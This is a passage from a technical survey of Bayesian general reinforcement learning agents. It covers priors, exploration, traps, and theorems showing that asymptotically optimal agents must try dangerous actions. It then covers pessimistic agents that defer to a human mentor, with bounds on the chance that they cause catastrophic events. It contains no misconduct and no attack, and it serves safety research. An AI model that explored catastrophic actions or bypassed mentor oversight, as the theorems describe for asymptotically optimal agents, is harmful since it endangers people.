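An advantage of the ignorance reading is that shifting the reward scale no longer changes what the agent does. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the worst continuation gets worse by the same amount, so the agent facing the lever still avoids the trap.

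Another common approach, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly ignores any candidate that makes no prediction and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the trap ends the interaction, only the good environment predicts anything after a pull. The agent therefore expects a reward of 1, whatever the value of $p$. At $p = 0.95$, the three approaches lead to different behaviour:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
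|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | Play safe | Pull |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | Play safe | Play safe |
| Ignore it and rescale | Pull | Pull |

The agent's beliefs about the lever don't change. Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some form of rescaling has a better philosophical basis. Planning for the worst is a separate decision that the designer has to defend on other grounds.

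### Whether experience can correct a bad prior

For pure prediction, Bayesians have a good answer to worries about the prior. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as data accumulate.

But an agent has to explore to get much of its data. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that discounts the future can't explore for long. It has to start collecting reward while it still knows little and relies heavily on its prior, so it explores too little to correct the prior's mistakes. This happens even without a rigged prior. Leike describes a theorem by Laurent Orseau that applies to every prior over a class that includes all computable environments. For any such prior, there is an environment where the Bayes-optimal agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring. The environment then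 changes so that exploring would bring more reward, but the agent never finds out and loses half of the maximum value at every step from then on.

Cole Wyeth defends AIXI against this objection in his essay *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. In his view, choosing a programming language is a way of giving the agent knowledge, and an agent that declines to explore because it expects harm is behaving sensibly. An example from the online discussion supports him. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment has to depend on the first theory's prior probability, so no rule that forces a fixed amount of exploration could be right for every prior.

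This defence makes the designer responsible for choosing a good prior, and nobody has a general method for doing so. One could require short translations between the chosen language and some reference language, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference language. Some participants in the discussion expect that any ordinary programming language would avoid dogmatic priors, though they have no proof.

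Wyeth's other suggestion is to give the agent a suitable history to learn from before letting it act alone. One commenter similarly proposes a training phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices. This can be very effective. Suppose the agent's prior enforces "always play safe", and the operator makes it inspect the lever once and then play safe. The look-alike environment predicted a reward of 0 forever after the inspection, so when the agent receives 0.5 at the next step, the look-alike's weight drops from 0.99 to 0 and the agent returns to its ordinary beliefs.

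But suppose the look-alike punishes only departures after step 1,000, when the operator has gone. Its predictions then match the ordinary mixture's throughout training, whatever the operator makes the agent do, so it keeps its 99%. The operator also can't demonstrate actions too dangerous to try. Another commenter imagines a prior that favours an environment exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No acceptable training phase would test this, so training would leave the agent just as keen to blow up the sun. The commenter concludes that training would help only if the prior were already good enough to become reliable after a known amount of training, and says that nobody has proposed such a prior.

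*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests extra exploration as a remedy. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a candidate at random according to the candidates' weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually test its dogmatic beliefs. If it correctly believed that pulling the lever leads to a trap, it would test that belief by pulling the lever, and would be trapped.

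## Traps, and why trying everything is dangerous

A designer who doesn't trust any prior could look for a policy that does well in every environment in the class. If some of those environments contain traps, there may be no such policy.

### Heaven or hell

Hutter gave the standard example in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first action leads either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. In the environment $\nu_1$, action 1 leads to heaven and action 2 to hell, and in $\nu_2$ the outcomes are swapped. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later presentation of the same theory, keeps the example and notes that it is hard even to say what one should expect of an agent claimed to be universally optimal.

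Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability $q$. Its value is $q$ in $\nu_1$ and $1-q$ in $\nu_2$, while an agent that knew its environment would get 1 in either. The policy's regrets are therefore $1-q$ and $q$. They add up to 1, so

$$\max\{\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \nu_1),\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \nu_2)\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every policy loses at least half the attainable value in one of the two environments, and tossing a coin gives the best guarantee. If there are ten actions and only one leads to heaven, the best guarantee is a tenth of the attainable value.

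Making the agent more patient doesn't help. The bound is the same for every discount factor, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only by taking an action it can't undo. Leike concludes that sublinear regret, meaning an average loss per step that tends to zero, is impossible in general environments. Plaut and colleagues describe the agent's dilemma when an untried action could lead to either paradise or disaster, so that the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

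### Which classes an agent can learn

A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has vanishing regret in every member as the agent becomes more patient:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma, \nu) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}$$

A patient agent loses little by spending more steps on learning. A set of slot machines is learnable in this sense, because a bad pull wastes only one step. The heaven-or-hell pair is not learnable, because the agent's regret in one of the two environments is at least 0.5 however patient it is.

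A class can contain a trap and still be learnable. In the original lever example, an agent that inspects and then acts on the result has a regret of $1-\gamma$ in the good environment and half that in the trap environment, or 0.01 and 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99.

Adding the faulty gauge changes this, because the agent can distinguish it from the good environment only by pulling. Let $D$ be the average share of the total discounted weight that remains when the agent pulls after a good result. $D$ is 1 if the agent pulls at the start and 0 if it never pulls. The regret is at least $0.5(1-D)$ in the good environment and at least $0.5D$ with the faulty gauge. Whatever $D$ is, the regret is therefore at least 0.25 in at least one of the two environments.

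A larger class of environments is harder to learn because the policy has to succeed in every one of them. The class of all programs includes the heaven-or-hell pair, so no policy can learn that class.

### Traps depend on how the beliefs are divided

Kosoy points out that whether a class is learnable can depend on how the designer describes the agent's uncertainty. In her example, action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these probabilities are part of a single known environment, the agent should take A. It may still end up in hell, but its regret is zero because no policy could have done better on average.

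Now suppose something settled where each action leads before the agent arrived, and the agent doesn't know the outcome. If the two outcomes are independent, there are four candidate environments:

| Where the actions lead | Weight | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to heaven | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| A to heaven, B to hell | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| A to hell, B to heaven | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Both to hell | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

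The two middle rows are the heaven-or-hell pair, so this class is unlearnable, although the agent's chances are the same as before. Kosoy's definition ties traps to regret, so the second description contains a trap and the first doesn't, even though the agent can't escape hell in either.

She also gives an example from physics. Suppose quantum events look random, but a deeper theory that nobody has found could predict them. A strategy that is optimal for an agent that knows only quantum mechanics could look suicidal to one that knows the deeper theory.

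A Bayes-optimal agent takes A under both descriptions because it plans with the mixture $\xi$, which is the same in both. Kosoy concludes that it is probably unrealistic to ask for an agent that almost certainly deals with every trap. She thinks designers can instead ask for an agent that acts optimally given their own beliefs.

It is hard to compute what that agent would do. Kosoy described this as an open problem in a short post, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*. Without traps, some polynomial-time algorithms approach Bayes-optimal performance as the agent becomes more patient. She later wrote that with traps, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and candidates. A fast general method would therefore also provide fast solutions to many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. She thinks the central question is which tractable approximations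 are reasonable.

One of her proposals is an "expanding safety envelope". Each candidate has a list of actions that are safe in it, and the agent explores using only actions on every remaining candidate's list. If what it learns rules out some candidates, more actions may become certain to be safe. In the original lever example, inspecting is safe in both candidates, and a good result shows that pulling is safe too. If the class includes the candidate with the faulty gauge, pulling never becomes certain to be safe, so the agent never pulls.

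### A weaker goal

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a goal that an agent can meet even in a class with traps. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, whichever member of the class is the true environment $\mu$,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average gap up to time $t$:

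$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left[ V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k}) \right] \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

The weak version of asymptotic optimality allows infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two slot machines, one paying 0 and the other 1. If a policy chooses the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero. But just before each bad choice the gap is at least $1-\gamma$, so the gap itself does not tend to zero and the policy fails the strong version.

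Both definitions measure the agent against the best it could do from where it is now, so an agent in hell counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable for learning agents in non-ergodic environments.

This makes the goal one-sided. An agent that pulls the lever without inspecting it meets even the strong definition in both of the original environments, because after pulling a bad lever it gets 0, which by then is the best possible value. An agent that plays safe forever fails both definitions in the good environment, where it stays 0.5 below the best value at every step.

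The goal is much more useful in recoverable environments, where early mistakes can be undone. Leike and colleagues prove that if an agent's expected gap tends to zero in such an environment, its regret is sublinear, as long as the discounting is well behaved and the agent's horizon grows more slowly than time. Doing well from the current position then eventually amounts to doing well overall.

### Three ways to explore enough

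An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, because some reward may appear late or only after a long sequence of unusual actions. But the agent gives up reward when it explores, so it also has to explore less and less over time.

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can achieve the strong version in the class of all deterministic computable environments, at least with computable discounting. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". With a discount factor of 0.9, after some time it never takes "down" three times in a row. Now suppose a second environment is identical until that time, but from then on gives a reward of 1 for the third consecutive "down" and every further one. The policy never takes that third "down", so it gets at most 0.5, when it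 could have had at least 0.81.

This argument need not apply to a random policy, which can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Even this is not enough in general environments. If something is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, such an agent will on average explore at just one of those steps in its whole life, so it could easily miss it. Three agents do better by using their beliefs to decide when or how to explore.

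A Thompson sampling agent draws a candidate environment at random, acts as if it were true for one effective horizon, then draws again. The true environment's weight never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what happens under the best policy. If another candidate predicts more reward, the agent will eventually draw that one too and test the prediction. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected gap tends to zero. They also show that the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it keeps returning to tests that lose reward, and each time it commits to the whole test. They left open whether it meets the weak definition, though Cohen and colleagues list it as an agent that does.

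Thompson sampling never inspects the lever, because the best policy is to pull it in the good environment and to play safe in the trap environment. Suppose the lever is a trap and the agent assigns this a probability of 0.3. Each time it samples an environment, it has a 70% chance of getting the good one and pulling the lever. If it gets the trap environment instead, it plays safe and learns nothing, so the odds are the same for the next sample. The chance that it avoids the trap for ten samples is about six in a million.

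**BayesExp.** This agent normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. But whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount by exploring, it spends a whole horizon on the actions that will teach it most. The usual measure of what it learns is information gain, which compares its weights after exploring (history $h'$) with its weights before (history $h$):

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h') \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

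An agent whose prior has finite entropy can gain only a finite amount of information, so it explores less and less often. The threshold also falls over time, so the agent doesn't overlook small uncertainties forever. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than time.

**Inq.** Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced an agent that considers exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step, it continues an expedition of $m$ steps with probability

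$$\min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain} \right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. At any time the agent could be at any of the $m$ stages of an expedition of length $m$, and the upper limits add up to 1 over all lengths and stages. The rest of the time it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. To finish a long expedition, it has to decide to continue at every step, so it is never locked into one.

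Inq's probability of exploring tends to zero as the information runs out. By then it can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, so it can choose the best one. This makes it strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded, as it is with a constant discount factor. (Solomonoff's weights have infinite entropy, so Inq uses weights that fall slightly faster with the length of the description.)

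An agent that seeks only information is indifferent between inspecting and pulling the original lever. When the class includes the faulty gauge, with the same prior weights as before (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the agent prefers to pull. Inspecting yields an expected 0.88 bits of information and pulling yields 0.97, because pulling separates the good environment from both of the bad ones. Inq would therefore pull the lever on a one-step expedition.

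### Curiosity killed the cat

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and requires it to explore all of them because they might contain hidden rewards. Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

The theorem has one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but its value must not approach 1:

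$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

If the class consists of all environments with computable probabilities and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every event $E$, with probability 1, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Here, an event $E$ is any set of complete infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent presses a certain button a hundred times. $E$ stays accessible if there is a computable plan, a recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation causes $E$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. If $E$ becomes inaccessible, from some point on the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with any fixed probability, however small.

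The event could be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately don't choose a definition, because the theorem holds for all of them. Destruction could mean that every later reward is 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If the agent never destroys itself, it must end up unable to do so. They call this incapacitation, since an agent that acts in the real world and has no way left of harming itself must have lost most of its other abilities too. (They exempt a chess program, which never had the ability in the first place.)

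A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities to cause it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

### One more try

The main step in the proof shows that the agent tries everything again and again. Suppose the agent can press a button every day, has pressed it three times without anything good happening, and will never press it again.

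Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the fourth press. From that press onwards, $\nu$ always gives reward 1 instead of the disaster that occurs in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is computable, $\nu$ is too, so it is in the class.

If the agent never presses the button a fourth time, everything it observes has the same probability in $\mu$ and $\nu$, so it behaves the same way and gets the same value in both. By the No Heaven assumption, this value stays below 1 by some margin. But in $\nu$ the agent is always one press away from heaven, so the best possible value is 1 every day. The agent's value stays below that by the same margin, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in $\nu$. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every environment in the class.

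So the agent can't stop after three presses. The same argument works for any other finite number, so the agent presses the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this result by induction from single actions to plans of any length.

The theorem holds because, if destruction stays accessible, some plan causes it with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$, and the agent will carry out this plan infinitely often. The chance of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

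The proof does not depend on the weight the agent gives to $\nu$. The agent may be almost certain that a fourth press is pointless or deadly, but it has to press anyway, because the guarantee must hold in every environment in the class. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

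Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way even if the true environment contains a heaven. They ran all three in 10 by 10 mazes where each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Over 20 runs, the agents explored until they fell into traps, and they earned less than Mentee, the paper's own agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor. These were approximate versions that planned only six steps ahead, but they failed within finite runs.

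Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps when an environment has them. The theorem is more surprising because it shows that asymptotically optimal agents do too, even though asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. It only requires the agent to do well eventually, from wherever it has ended up.

### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Orseau showed that such an agent can stop exploring, which looks like a defect if the goal is to learn the best policy. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

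They illustrate it with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always pays 0.5. In the candidate environment $\nu_i$, action 1 pays 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards. In one more candidate, $\nu_\infty$, action 1 never pays anything. The prior weights are

$$w(\nu_\infty) = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)} \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

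Time starts at step 0, and $\nu_0$ has a weight of 1/4. If the agent tries action 1 at step 0, it has a one in four chance of getting a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step and can go back to action 0. The value of trying once is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

Never trying is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every $\nu_i$ with $i \le 100$. The remaining ones have a combined prior weight of only 1/204, so the probability of $\nu_\infty$ rises to 102/103. Even if all the remaining candidates were to pay from the very next try, the value of trying again would be at most

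$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, and the agent gets no new evidence about action 1 while it takes action 0, so it never tries action 1 again. The same bound rules out another try after any failure at step 9 or later.

If the true environment is $\nu_{150}$, the agent loses half of the attainable value at every step from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually discover the reward, but in $\nu_\infty$ it would keep trying action 1 forever. Here a failed try wastes only one step. If a failed try could also destroy the agent, the Bayes-optimal agent would have even more reason to stop trying action 1, but the asymptotically optimal agent would still have to continue.

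*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) points out that this caution makes the agent explore too little to correct its prior.

### How much ordinary knowledge helps

The look-alike heavens in the proof are absurd, and a designer may not care whether an agent would do well in them. One online commenter objected that the theorem is about agents that succeed in any possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the commenter argued, so they can act well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure of it, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it. Slowing science where a discovery might be catastrophic would be an example of choosing safety.

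The objection is right that the proof fails if the class excludes the environment where the fourth press leads to heaven. An agent that knows how the button works doesn't need to keep pressing it. But the agent can exclude environments on this basis only for actions whose effects it already understands. When an experiment might be either very valuable or ruinous, a realistic class has to include both possibilities, because excluding either would be a guess.

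Another commenter pointed out that people often explore safely. For example, they try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, but they are confident that the food won't kill them. The agent with the faulty gauge can't separate these two uncertainties, because the pull that would show whether the lever is good could also ruin the agent.

Kosoy has tried to formalise the hope that the real world usually gives some warning. She imagines a series of increasingly capable learners, each able to explore safely by using what the previous ones learned. For example, people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. Her discussion partner agreed that the physical world has helpful features, such as local effects that mostly die away, but doubted that it is safe enough for agents built on this assumption. If an agent using Thompson sampling assigned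 a 5% probability to an environment where nuclear war was beneficial, it would have a 5% chance of starting one each time it drew a new candidate environment.

A Bayes-optimal agent can use ordinary knowledge without ruling out any candidate environment, by giving the absurd ones very little weight. When asked why the paper doesn't recommend such agents, Cohen answered that they handle the trade-off between learning and safety less badly than asymptotically optimal agents, but that nothing ensures they handle it well, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. He advises that an agent not explore at all, and that a person or some other trusted party explore instead.

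## Planning for the worst credible environment

An agent that leaves exploration to others must still decide how to respond to the dangers it already suspects. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs them against possible gains, so it pulls the lever without looking when the probability of a trap is 0.1. A more cautious agent could choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, this rule is useless over a large class of programs, because for every action the class contains an environment where that action leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which bad possibilities are credible.

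### Robust planning in Markov decision processes

Operations researchers met this problem when they estimated the transition probabilities of an MDP from data. The usual practice was to treat the estimates as exact. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, warns that ignoring the errors can seriously degrade the resulting policy. He gives each state $s$ and action $a$ a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of transition probabilities that are consistent with the data, and plans for the worst member of each set:

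$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{T \in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s')\big[(1-\gamma)\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum added. One can read it as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks, from the set, the probabilities that are worst for the agent. The set can be a confidence region, which contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses such regions to give the policy a probabilistic guarantee.

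In MDPs, this caution sacrifices little performance and requires little extra computation. In Iyengar's simulations, policies built for 95% confidence lost about 15% of their value when the estimates were right, but had more than 2.5 times the value of ordinary policies in the worst case. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that suitable uncertainty sets add almost nothing to the computation needed to find a policy. In their path-planning example, even a crude guess at the size of the errors greatly improved the worst-case expected travel time.

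The equation lets the adversary choose afresh at every step, an assumption called rectangularity. Iyengar uses an urn to show how this can make a bet look worse than it is. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and then reveals its colour. A bet that pays 1 for red is worth 1/3 whatever the mix. But an adversary that can change the mix between the two announcements can first make all 60 balls green, so that "not green" has probability 1/3, and then make them all blue, so that a ball that is not green has probability 1/3 of being red. The bet then seems to be worth only 1/9. Iyengar considers rectangularity reasonable for road traffic, which changes before a driver returns to the same junction, but less reasonable for an unknown quantity that stays fixed.

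### Optimism as a way to explore

The same equation with a maximum in place of the minimum describes an optimist. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, studied optimistic agents in environments that can depend on the whole history. Their agent keeps a finite set of candidates and follows

$$\pi^\circ = \arg\max_\pi \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

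Optimism leads an agent to explore because it acts on the candidate environment with the highest predicted reward, and either gets that reward or learns that the candidate is wrong. If the candidates are deterministic and one of them is true, each wrong prediction eliminates at least one candidate, so there can be at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ of them. With 100 candidates and a discount factor of 0.9, Sunehag and Hutter's bound implies that the agent falls more than 0.01 short of the best value still attainable on at most about 4,400 steps over its lifetime.

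An agent may know the value of each option only as a range. If it seeks only to reduce its uncertainty, it might choose an option worth between 0 and 0.3 over one worth between 0.7 and 0.8, although the first can't be better. An optimist would never do this, but it would choose an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 over the one worth between 0.7 and 0.8, because its best case is slightly better. A pessimist would choose the option worth between 0.7 and 0.8, because its worst case is 0.7 rather than 0.2.

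Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that their bound compares the agent's performance only with what it can still achieve, so an agent can satisfy the bound by destroying itself. They suggest that a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one candidate environment, and that an optimist then choose among the rest. In the heaven-or-hell example, the pessimist would rule out both actions, and the agent would have to reconsider them.

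### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter took the optimistic agent as their model and replaced the maximum over candidates with a minimum. They also specified which candidates count. At each step, the agent ranks the candidates by posterior weight, $\nu^1$ being the most probable, $\nu^2$ the next, and so on. It goes down the ranking until the total weight exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses:

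$$k = \min\Big\{ j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} w(\nu^i \mid h_{<t}) > \beta \Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{M}^\beta_t = \{\nu^1, \dots, \nu^k\}$$

It then finds the policy with the best worst-case value over this set and takes that policy's next action:

$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

After the next observation, the agent updates the weights, forms a new set and plans again. When every plan has a worst-case value of 0, a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) chooses the action instead.

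The agent takes the minimum over environments, but it still averages over chance events within each one. Suppose the agent knows that pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.9 and 0 forever with probability 0.1, decided by chance at the moment of the pull. The lever then has value 0.9, and the agent pulls it at every $\beta$. Now suppose the result was fixed beforehand, and the agent gives weight 0.9 to the environment where the lever gives 1 and weight 0.1 to the one where it gives 0. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ then refuses to pull the lever, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent treats the two cases alike because the odds are the same.

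The definition also makes the adversary choose one environment for the whole plan, which matters when information is valuable. For instance, the heaven-or-hell example could include a gauge that shows which action leads to heaven but takes one unrewarded step to consult. Consulting the gauge and then acting on it would have value 0.9 in both candidates, so the pessimistic agent would consult it. If the adversary could switch environments after the reading, the gauge would be worthless. The algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix takes the minimum separately at each imagined step, so it would miss the gauge's value.

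### The lever with a pessimist

Now give the agent the original lever, with $\beta = 0.95$ and a discount factor of 0.9. If the probability $p$ of the trap is below 0.05, the good environment alone has more than 95% of the weight. It is then the only member of the set, and the agent pulls. For $p$ from 0.05 to 0.95 the set contains both environments, and the worst-case values are

$$\text{pull: } \min(1, 0) = 0, \qquad \text{inspect: } \min(0.9, 0.45) = 0.45, \qquad \text{play safe: } 0.5$$

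The agent plays safe. It won't inspect, because in the worst case it gives up one step's reward to find a trap it was going to avoid anyway. Even if inspecting lost no reward, it would only do as well as playing safe. The agent learns nothing about the lever by playing safe, so it will play safe forever.

| Probability of the trap | Bayes-optimal | Pessimist, β = 0.95 | Pessimist, β = 0.5 | Optimist over the β = 0.95 set |
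|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Pull | Pull | Pull | Pull |
| 0.10 | Pull | Play safe | Pull | Pull |
| 0.30 | Inspect | Play safe | Pull | Pull |
| 0.60 | Inspect | Play safe | Play safe | Pull |
| 0.90 | Play safe | Play safe | Play safe | Pull |

At $p = 0.1$ the pessimist with $\beta = 0.95$ avoids the gamble that the Bayes-optimal agent accepts. At $p = 0.3$ it gives up a lot of expected value to stay safe, even though inspecting would also have protected it completely and has an expected value of 0.765. Sunehag and Hutter's combination does better here. Its pessimist rules out only the pull, and its optimist then prefers inspecting, which could yield a value of 0.9.

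A low $\beta$ can make the agent bolder than a Bayes-optimal one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.3$, the trap isn't in the set, so the agent pulls the lever as though it were certain that the lever is good. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the agent plans only for the most probable environment.

### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Such an event $E$ could be "the agent pulls the lever" or, in an example from Cohen's announcement of the design, "everyone is probably about to be dead". The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent or know that it is bad.

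Let $\mu_E$ be the look-alike that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards, and let $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ be the ratio of their prior weights. If the class contains both, then

$$P\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time by its own choice}\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The bound covers the agent's whole life. It allows $E$ to happen when the mentor chooses the action.

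The proof begins with the weights. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore keeps their ratio at $c_E$:

$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$$

The look-alike can lose weight only if the true environment does too. By the supermartingale bound, the probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\, w(\mu))$, which is the failure probability in the theorem.

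Suppose the weight stays above that level. Then $\mu_E$ has a weight above $1-\beta$ until $E$ happens. The candidates the agent leaves out of its set have a combined weight below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ can't be among them.

With $\mu_E$ in the set, any plan whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, because $\mu_E$ predicts no reward from then on. The agent therefore prefers a plan with a positive worst-case value if one exists, and otherwise the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not cause $E$ by its own choice, which completes the proof.

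The candidate that keeps the agent careful may be entirely wrong about what $E$ would do, and it can remain in the set because nobody has tested it. The bound also doesn't depend on the discount factor. An impatient agent may accept a trap whose harm arrives fifty steps later, but $\mu_E$ predicts that the reward stops at once, which matters even to an impatient agent.

In the earlier class with the good environment, the trap and the faulty gauge, let $E$ be the first pull and suppose the lever is good. The faulty gauge is then the look-alike $\mu_E$, and $c_E\, w(\mu)$ is its prior weight, 0.1. With $\beta = 0.999$, the theorem implies that the agent never pulls the lever on its own with probability at least 99%. This is the promised behaviour, but it keeps the agent from a lever that would have given a reward of 1 forever.

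Cohen and Hutter draw two corollaries. First, "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take" is also an event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take such an action if a program can recognise the event quickly enough. Second, $E$ is probably of no use to the agent as a means to something else. Any plan that passes through $E$ has a worst-case value of 0 from that point on, so no later reward can make $E$ worthwhile.

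### How much pessimism the theorem needs

To limit the chance of failure to 1%, a designer needs $1-\beta$ to be at most a hundredth of the look-alike's prior weight. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01 and the event takes 20 bits to describe, so that $c_E$ is about $2^{-20}$. Then

$$1-\beta = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 2^{-20} \approx 10^{-10}$$

The agent must add candidates until the ones it leaves out have a combined weight below one in ten billion. With $\beta = 0.95$, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem gives no guarantee about this event.

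Each additional bit in the description of $E$ halves the permitted $1-\beta$. A 40-bit event would need $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-16}$. In ordinary computer text, 20 bits is less than three characters, but the description of $E$ can reuse parts of the program for $\mu$, which may already represent things such as people and buildings.

However, a single $\beta$ covers many events. The only condition in the proof that can fail is that the true environment keeps enough weight. When this condition holds, every look-alike with $c_E \ge 2^{-20}$ stays in the set until its event happens. The 1% is therefore the chance of failure for all these events together, including those nobody has thought of.

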